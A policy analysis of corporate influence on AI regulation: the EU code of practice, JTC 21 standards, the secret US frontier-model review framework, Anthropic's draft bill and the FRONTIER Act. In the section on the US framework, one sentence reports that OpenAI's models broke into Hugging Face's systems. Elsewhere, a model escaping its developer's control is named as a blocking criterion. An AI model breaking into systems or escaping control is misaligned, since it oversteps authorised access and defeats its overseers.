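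Torchio and Goodger treat these changes as concessions, but neither they nor the campaigners identify a company that asked for the whistleblower protections to be removed. Some experts had argued that the code went beyond the Act, and the drafters may have made cuts for that reason.

Companies fought hardest over copyright. An early draft would have required developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on data they obtained from others. The third draft only required them to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about it. Google and Microsoft had complained that the earlier wording reversed the burden of proof by making developers show that they had respected copyright. By Torchio and Goodger's reading, the final code does reverse it, but its measures are largely limited to data that companies collect by crawling the web, so they may not cover developers that get their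 data in other ways.

### The threat not to sign

Because the code was voluntary, companies could bargain by threatening to stay out. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper, and its top lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on its participation. In April 2025 the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. A civil society representative told campaigners that the drafters didn't want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

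Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU gave big companies a way to weaken the code by treating those companies' signatures as the measure of its success. They also think the threat of refusing to sign was weaker than it looked, because a company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show that its own approach works equally well, which takes more effort than following the code. The Commission could also make the code the official way to assess compliance without anyone's signature. They recall that Google, which once said it couldn't cope with requests under the "right to be forgotten", now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year.

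They underrate one drawback of refusal. If most developers had stayed out, a small AI Office would have had to judge each company's own alternative from scratch.

According to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing on 30 July 2025. Defenders of the code can fairly cite Meta's refusal to sign as evidence that the industry did not dictate the text, since it would presumably have been happy to sign a text it had dictated. But Meta announced its decision in February, before the third draft existed, so its refusal is weak evidence about the final wording. It also doesn't show how much the companies that signed had gained by then.

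### The committee that writes the standards

Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission asked them in May 2023 for standards to support the AI Act. The Commission has no official figures on which interests JTC 21's members represent, so Corporate Europe Observatory made its own count.

For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), researchers searched LinkedIn for people who said they worked on JTC 21. They added people whom others had named in posts, and a few from conference biographies and similar pages. They found 143 people:

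| Employer or background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies made up 55 percent. More than half of the corporate members worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for US ones. The researchers found four current Microsoft employees, four from IBM, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. They named nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the count is better evidence about large technology firms in general than about frontier developers.

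The Commission said there were more than 200 experts, so the count missed at least a quarter of them. There could be bias in who advertises their membership, though the researchers saw no reason to expect it. Consultants have more commercial reason than civil servants to mention it on LinkedIn, while a company that wanted to be discreet could ask its staff to say nothing.

The Commission has given inconsistent answers. In January 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still had the majority, which it called "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities and universities. That figure comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group launched in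 March 2025. The results are on a platform that the public can't open, and the Commission didn't say how many members had replied. The two counts may also classify people differently. For example, a self-employed consultant could be listed as a consultancy in one and as an independent in the other.

CEN and CENELEC sent their own reply, which addressed transparency rather than numbers. They said they had done more than usual to keep the public informed, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Each draft standard also goes to a public enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which leads the inclusiveness group, explains in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that anyone from a member country with a stake in the matter can comment at that stage without belonging to a national standards body.

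Headcounts also don't show how the committee makes decisions. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, vote on drafts. The four organisations that receive EU money to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment have no vote. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies, and Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. One anonymous expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". In another national committee, an official said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text.

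Those who contribute text early have an advantage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, said that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as a starting point. The company then has less to change if the finished standard stays close to that policy.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations should manage AI. A Microsoft employee edited it and also edited JTC 21's work on the same subject. One expert on both committees said that large US companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality-management standard under the AI Act. Others objected that it covered organisations and their processes, whereas the Act covers products. Its definition of risk was also unsuitable because it meant risk to the organisation, which would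 have let a company weigh harm to people against its own profit.

The argument delayed work on the standard by more than a year. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, and the Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable. So the checks worked in this case, though slowly. They may not catch everything. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled international ones, and corporate representatives had edited six of the seven international texts that listed an editor.

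The Commission has several ways to catch a slanted standard. Seven officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including requirements with the wrong level of detail. The Commission will also do the final assessment itself, whereas for earlier standards it used the consultancy EY, which has people on JTC 21. It can't rewrite a standard's technical content, but if it finds a standard inadequate, it can write its own specifications instead or refuse to publish the reference, in which case the standard gives no presumption of conformity.

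Some critics think technical standard-setting is the wrong method for this law. Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, both involved in the AI standards work, accept that the European system works well for product compatibility and minimum levels of health and safety. But they argue in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* that it has serious shortcomings for fundamental rights. More civil society participation would only partly answer them, because a committee of engineers and campaigners would still decide how much bias the law allows.

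The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. Late that year, JTC 21 presented a new schedule with strict time limits for resolving comments, but by February 2026 the Commission had not published a reference to any AI Act standard and was considering guidance to fill the gap. Gardhouse and colleagues note that in June 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies welcomed the delay because it kept the work at the international level. They offered no proof, and disputes over substance explain at least some of the delay.

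### Who may read a standard

Standards bodies usually sell their standards. Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, two non-profit groups, asked the Commission for free copies of some harmonised standards, and the Commission refused. Under EU rules on access to documents, it must withhold a document if releasing it would harm commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure.

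In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (C-588/21 P), decided on 5 March 2024, the European Court of Justice held that harmonised standards "form part of EU law" because of their legal effects, even though private organisations write them. Since people must have free access to the law, the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, and the Commission had to disclose the standards. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* cites this ruling alongside *James Elliott Construction* (2016), in which the Court said that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail.

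Corporate Europe Observatory relied on both rulings in a complaint to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the employers of JTC 21's members, the clients of its consultants, and the minutes and working documents. The Commission replied that a standard has legal effects only after its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the ruling doesn't cover drafts or minutes, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. It also said it had no document showing who employed the members, because the committee's platform lists only the national body that appointed each member.

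In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position in its ruling on minutes or lists of participants. If the Commission is right, the public gets free access to an AI standard only when it is finished. People can read and comment on the wording earlier, during the public enquiry, but they may not learn which company proposed it.

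The complaint also suggested that JTC 21 should follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and that the committee needs their expertise. In effect, it accepted that these companies have a conflict by the standard it applies to its own advisers. Needing their expertise is a good reason not to exclude them, but publishing a list of employers, as the complaint requested, would exclude nobody. The Commission's only response to that request was that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model.

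Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and meaningfully reviews their standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions.

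### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers that signed the code got more than an easier way to show compliance. After publishing the code, the AI Office announced a one-year grace period for signatories that released models after 2 August 2025, and said it would be more lenient with them when considering proceedings and fines. The grace period ended in August 2026, when the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect. The Commission can now demand information, run its own evaluations, order a developer to reduce a risk, and take a model off the market.

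Signatories still do much of the interpreting. Each developer makes the initial decision about which unlisted risks are systemic and whether a new model is "similarly safe" to an old one. The AI Office can disagree, but under the reporting rule it may not see the full reasoning until the model is on sale. Torchio and Goodger want developers to send interim reports before release. They also want the AI Office to hire more technical staff, and compare the office with the UK's AI Security Institute, which has 250 employees.

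The AI Office is due to review the code by 2027. By then the signatories will have up to two years' experience applying it, so they will again be the best-informed participants in the discussion. Torchio and Goodger want the Commission to write rules for drafting codes before it produces more of them, to make the process more transparent and the representation of interests fairer.

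## Who has seen the US government's framework for testing frontier models?

The US government has written a framework for examining powerful AI models before release but has not published the text or any drafts, so the public can't compare versions as it can with Europe's code. Officials have shown the framework to a selected group of companies, three of which commented on an earlier version. Most of what everyone else knows about it comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

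### From the order to the August meeting

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack computer systems, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, they had to design the voluntary framework with developers. The White House added that this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence.

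The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* reports that what was earlier planned as a mandatory 90-day review became a voluntary one of up to 30 days. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly already discussing the plan with the White House in May, so they may have argued for the change, but what they asked for isn't public.

The government soon gave developers a reason to doubt that cooperation was optional. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a directive that led to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, being suspended worldwide within 90 minutes. The bureau had never used that power over an AI model before, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a non-profit group's lawsuit to obtain the framework. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Protect Democracy also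 alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. A developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model would probably consider both episodes.

Stan, citing the Financial Times, reported that officials were negotiating with companies in early July over benchmarks and timelines for new models, and over who would get access to them in the US and abroad. An announcement seemed days away. On 29 July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the review process, the definition of a frontier model, and whether the framework was truly voluntary among the open questions.

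The agencies finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed this but would not describe its contents. The order doesn't classify the framework, but the official told reporters that the administration wasn't obliged to "broadcast" everything unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

On 4 August White House staff went over the text with invited companies. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta as expected guests, and Forlini adds Microsoft and Nvidia. Accounts differ on whether the companies saw the finished framework or a draft, which they could still ask to change.

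### What is in it

Reporters have assembled an outline of the framework, mainly from people briefed on the August meeting. The table combines the order's text with the contents reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

| Subject | Known or reported | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk | What either condition means, and the classified hacking threshold |
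| Government access | Up to 30 days | How officials test a model, and what they do if they find a problem |
| Security | Models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them | The confidentiality and intellectual-property terms |
| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the administration | Which officials, and how they settle disagreements |
| Trusted partners | Selected organisations get a model early | Who they are, and whether foreign governments qualify |

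Under the order, the government has up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, who get it before the public does. The whole process could therefore take longer than a month, although news reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

One reported term would burden developers by giving "employees" only limited access to the model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, a company could not freely use its best new model internally while officials examined it. Earlier proposals for AI rules often overlooked such internal use.

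The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and explicitly states that nothing in it restricts such models after release. Three people familiar with the policy described the same exemption to Politico (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

It isn't obvious who gains from exempting open models. Companies that release them and are trying to catch up with the leaders face one fewer obstacle, but some of these companies told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models because the government had reviewed them. The exemption also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary scheme probably couldn't have reached them anyway. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source says the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good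 graces".

### Which companies were told

There is strong evidence that some companies knew the rules while others did not. Officials told the firms at the August meeting that the administration would not release the framework, and several news organisations confirmed this independently. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only companies taking part in the process will get the details.

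The size of the group is less clear. Forlini's sources said "a variety of smaller companies" attended on 4 August. Nolan's source said only a handful were in the briefing room, and Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations. These accounts may be compatible, since a company can be much smaller than Microsoft and still be one of the larger AI developers. But outsiders can't check, because nobody has published a list of who attended.

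In a competition for a contract, lawyers would call this problem unequal access to information. The harm depends on what an excluded company would have done with the text. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework, so for now they lose little by not knowing its terms. A developer approaching the frontier loses more, because it can't tell whether its next model will be covered or plan its release around a review. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms without a briefing might not opt in because they knew too little. That would also be bad for the government, which wants to see their models.

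Early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable to security companies and banks, but they cannot find out how officials choose the trusted partners who receive it. Protect Democracy argues in its complaint that independent developers of open-source software seem to have no way to apply.

Independent researchers also didn't know what the government tests for. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed accounts of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. Protect Democracy points out that the people now working on safeguards can't know whether the government's review checks for this kind of failure. They may be duplicating a government test or relying on one that doesn't exist.

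### The lawsuit and the letter

On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records. It received no documents and sued on 1 September. The group wants the text, the names of the participants, the terms they accepted and the criteria for granting access to models. It isn't requesting the hacking benchmarks or the threshold, which are classified. It also objects that the government has never said which law authorizes the framework. The suit also covers Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July without naming any participating companies.

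On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories included the left-leaning consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity. They agree on very little about technology policy, so the letter is harder to dismiss as one side's campaign.

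The letter's signatories argued on democratic grounds that the public and Congress should know how the government uses the framework, which gives it a first look at very powerful technology and some power to restrict it. Congress is also writing its own AI laws and could learn from the text. The signatories also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies "may unduly influence market structure, enable regulatory capture, and entrench" those companies' models. The framework was only weeks old, and they gave no example of a company that had already lost business this way.

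The administration did not publish the framework in response. It was still secret on 13 October, when the legal site Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), and there was no sign of a release by early December.

### Reasons for secrecy

The government has given little explanation. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. TechRadar reported that the White House argued that parts of the evaluation legitimately need protection. That argument is reasonable for the hacking benchmarks, but the order already classifies those and does not classify the framework.

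The Next Web makes a better case for the government, arguing that a published framework would show a hostile state what American reviewers check and what they miss. For example, if the text showed that officials tested only for hacking, an adversary would know to look for other, untested dangerous abilities. The companies may also have a fair claim to keep some terms private, such as how they protect an unreleased model from theft.

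These are reasons to withhold some passages, but details such as the length of a review, the agency in charge and how a company applies would be of little use to an attacker. The coalition accepted that the government might need to hold back some portions for confidentiality or national security, so The Next Web's claim that it did not engage with the security argument is slightly unfair. In procurement, a buyer often publishes the rules of a competition and shares sensitive technical documents only with approved bidders.

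Secrecy also protects the test less than it might seem, because the order lets officials share their assessments with AI developers "as appropriate". The companies taking the test may therefore know more about it than anyone else outside government, and a test-taker who knows the questions is usually a bigger threat to a test than a stranger who does. Companies need some information to judge whether a model under development is likely to be covered, but knowing the exact threshold would also let them keep a model just below it.

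The White House has published other terms agreed with the same companies. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a separate four-point accord on audits and internal controls, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as part of a self-regulatory approach. In December the White House announced that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Because these terms are public, outsiders can see where the accord may be weak. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

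### Did companies shape the text?

Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft before the August deadline. This is the best evidence that companies were involved, and it fits Trump's instruction to design the framework with developers. The White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies, but those talks took place after the text was complete and were about next steps.

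Developers that give feedback on the US framework don't necessarily get the changes they want. Outsiders have nothing like Google and Microsoft's papers on the European code, which they could compare with the next draft. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, complained that there was "no visibility" into which firms or other organisations were helping to shape the framework. She also said that the public can't judge the quality of benchmarks it hasn't seen.

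Some of the reported terms suit developers and others don't. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to launch rather than early versions. This suits developers, who would rather not hand over unfinished work, but it also saves the government from testing a model that will soon change. Limits on staff access don't suit developers. If OpenAI and Anthropic had written the framework purely for their own benefit, they probably wouldn't have exempted their cheaper open rivals from a review they undergo themselves, unless they expected the review to serve as a seal of approval.

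Nvidia had a clearer interest in the exemption. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, advocates open models and met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before the August meeting. Nvidia staff attended the August meeting, and Axios' sources said open models came up there. But the administration may have exempted open models for its own reasons, such as wanting American ones to compete with China's.

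Developers appear to have had the least influence over the hacking threshold, the part of the system closest to a pass mark, because the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside has the job of catching mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money, but using them would take extra time, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

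### The Commerce Department's testing office

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, was already testing unreleased models. When it announced agreements with three developers on 5 May, four weeks before the order, it named them and said how many evaluations it had completed. Outsiders therefore know more about who takes part in CAISI's testing than about who has joined the framework.

In a letter to Trump on 11 May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) recommended building on that record and giving CAISI at least a technical advisory role in any review. The group thought it sensible to seek experts from the leading companies, but asked the administration to add academics and independent research organisations. It also proposed a public catalogue of test methods and findings, excluding trade secrets and dangerous material. The administration consulted the companies but has published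 no such catalogue for the framework.

The order gave CAISI no role by name. It required the agencies designing the framework to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, which houses CAISI. But it did not list the Commerce Department among those the NSA director must consult about the threshold. So CAISI, which has the most public record of testing these models, may have had little say over which ones count as dangerous.

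The government has since renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The story relies on unnamed sources, and an informal reporting line doesn't show that anyone has altered a test result.

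It weakens a protection that developers and the public both need. The White House negotiates with the companies whose models the office tests, and has signed an accord with six of them. It could press the testers to go easy on a company it favours, or to be hard on one it is quarrelling with, as it was with Anthropic earlier in the year. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested that reviewers step aside when their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the company under review. That rule would not cover pressure from the White House, which can be in a dispute with a company when the testers' agency is not.

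## What happens when developers propose the law, or the body that will judge them?

The White House has kept its testing framework private, but in October 2026 Politico published a proposed law that Anthropic had drafted and circulated to congressional offices. Developers have also proposed organisations to test their models, and have backed a bill under which they would probably hire their own auditors. One way to judge these proposals is to ask whether they would loosen or tighten the constraints on the companies supporting them. The answer depends on what they are compared with, because a bill can be stricter than current law but weaker than a competing bill.

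### The changes Anthropic asked for in 2024

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and guard against "critical harms" such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. It allowed the state attorney general to sue a company for breaking these rules even if no harm had occurred.

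In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. The company argued that the science of AI safety was too young for the state to prescribe precautions, and wanted developers to choose their own and be held responsible for the results. Wiener amended the bill the next month.

| Anthropic's request | The amended bill |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before any harm occurs | The attorney general could seek civil penalties only after harm or during an imminent threat to public safety |
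| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | Dropped the division and gave some of its work to a board in an existing agency |
| Let courts consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether it took reasonable care | Adopted, with a comparison to other developers' plans |
| Drop the duty on computing providers to check who buys very large amounts of computing power | Kept the duty |

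Wiener also removed the criminal penalty for false statements to the state and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a less demanding duty to take "reasonable care".

On 21 August Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. OpenAI wrote the same day to oppose the amended bill, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed the amendments as window dressing. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones in risky uses might be just as dangerous.

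Most of the changes helped Anthropic and every other large developer. Anthropic already had a safety plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a requirement to write one added little work, and the amendments removed a regulator that might have criticised the plan. The rule on the quality of plans is harder to classify. After a disaster, it would have hurt a company with a weak plan, but Anthropic had reason to think its own would compare well.

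OpenAI opposed the amended bill, so Anthropic did not simply deliver what the industry wanted. But the amendments relied heavily on penalties after the fact, which are a poor deterrent for the worst cases because a company that had caused mass casualties might not survive to pay them.

### OpenAI and the FRONTIER Act

The main bill on frontier developers in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. Its sponsors took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

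The bill's duties depend on the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists them as model cards (documents that describe a model and its test results), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed private organisation to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers, according to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay that criticises this approach.

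The bill would also override, or "preempt", state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 (Hashim 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Preemption is often the part of a federal bill that companies care about most.

In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and testing before a model's release (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Days later Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for third-party audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

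An audit requirement would add to OpenAI's legal obligations, because no federal law now makes it hire an outside auditor. Preemption would reduce them by replacing several state laws with one federal law. The size of that benefit depends on what the states would otherwise do, and some were considering stricter rules. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the companies disagreed about it. A company that expected such laws to pass might prefer a federal audit requirement even if it would rather have no audit at all. OpenAI's support for only parts of the federal bill also leaves it free to seek changes to the rest.

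Auditors have doubts about the FRONTIER Act. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the act a meaningful step forward but says oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records that companies make at the time of each decision.

### The bill that Anthropic drafted

Anthropic's draft has the same basic design as the FRONTIER Act. Under both, outside evaluators would assess developers for catastrophic risk, and federal law would replace many state rules. They differ in who may be an evaluator and who may stop a model.

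| Question | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate? | Firms that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Firms that hold a licence |
| What happens to state laws on frontier AI? | Federal law overrides them, and state legislatures and courts may not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk | Federal law overrides them, without the extra limit on suspending a model |
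| How hard is it to block a model? | Commerce must persuade a federal court, under a demanding test | Easier, by Hashim's account |

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that a model could be blocked only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The court would decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

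Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This wording gives a developer's lawyers a statutory argument that the government lacks, though a judge would hardly overlook the harm, since the government's petition would describe it. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is today to get a court order restricting a frontier model.

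A second complaint was about the evaluators. They could accept payment from the developer as long as it didn't depend on the result, and would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that unless evaluators were licensed, they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The payment rule wouldn't prevent this, because a developer could pay a strict evaluator in full and hire a more lenient one next time.

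Hashim's third objection was that the draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Since the draft would also displace state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time. Inflexibility is an odd weakness in a proposal from Anthropic, which had objected to SB 1047's original text, arguing that the field was changing too quickly for fixed rules.

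Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him at length and rebuts him point by point. Cimino said the company would revise the preemption wording to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He said the power to block was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, and compared it to the way courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces.

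Mowshowitz replied that workplace law supports the opposite conclusion, because it lets a court issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He also argued that ordinary workplace dangers are a poor guide to AI, where a mistake might be permanent. He thinks the government should be able to stop a model before arguing the case in court.

Cimino defended the thresholds as coming straight from California law, though he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz pointed out that they had always been a compromise between industry, which wanted them higher, and people worried about AI, who wanted them lower. SB 1047 had set its damage figure at $500 million, half the later figure. A number that companies helped negotiate in one state can therefore look like a neutral starting point when one of them proposes it to Congress.

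Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's desire to protect itself after the executive branch recently targeted it. That concern was reasonable, since the government had forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June. But the draft might not have prevented a repeat. Stanciuc reports that it would stop any other agency from suspending a model, while Cimino said it wouldn't replace the government's national security powers or export controls. Both can be right only if the ban doesn't cover export controls, which the government used in June.

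The draft would be stricter on Anthropic than current federal law. It would make outside evaluation compulsory, and Hashim considers it better than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment and the use of AI to automate AI research. But it is more lenient than the FRONTIER Act in its rules on who evaluates developers and who can stop them, where developers have the most direct interest. This doesn't prove that Anthropic wrote those rules for its own benefit. The company gave a somewhat persuasive public-interest reason for limiting the power to block models, but no comparable reason for letting evaluators certify themselves.

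In December 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some congressional offices had asked for the legislative text, that he had not read it, and that his team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026)). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he also admitted in his post that the preemption clause was too broad and said federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed. He defended the company's record since SB 1047 as an attempt to get the strictest rules that were politically possible.

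If Anthropic keeps to that position on state law, it will be asking to be treated more strictly than its own draft proposed. Its response to future bills will show whether it does, because it has promised to support mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and limits on releasing dangerous models.

Officials sometimes ask companies for wording, as congressional offices did here. Cimino said lawmakers wanted to know what Anthropic's published ideas would look like as a bill. Few people can write such a bill, and offices with small staffs had little else to start from. However, Cimino said the company had sent its draft to only a few offices, so most of the draft's critics saw it only because someone leaked it.

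### A standards body run by the industry

Developers have also proposed who should apply the rules. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a US-led standards body to test frontier models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Hassabis's essay had prompted the talks. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the talks had started before Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

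FINRA is a more demanding model than the word "self-regulation" suggests. Most firms that sell securities to the American public must belong to it by law. It writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The firms' fees fund its work. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions.

An AI body with all these features would constrain its founders considerably. They would lose control over when they release a model, and Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory. Without that law, a developer that disliked a result could leave, and no agency would check the tests the founders had written. A voluntary body might even leave its founders less constrained, if lawmakers saw it as a reason to delay legislation.

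The Trump administration has leaned towards the voluntary version. A White House official told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that companies have the most expertise and should agree on what they want. The official said companies could slow down their own models if they thought the danger was that serious, adding, "These people are not 12-year-olds." At the end of September the president held a ceremony for the voluntary accord on audits and internal controls, which he called "almost a constitution". KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself on Safety* found investors and start-up founders in San Francisco delighted with the hands-off approach.

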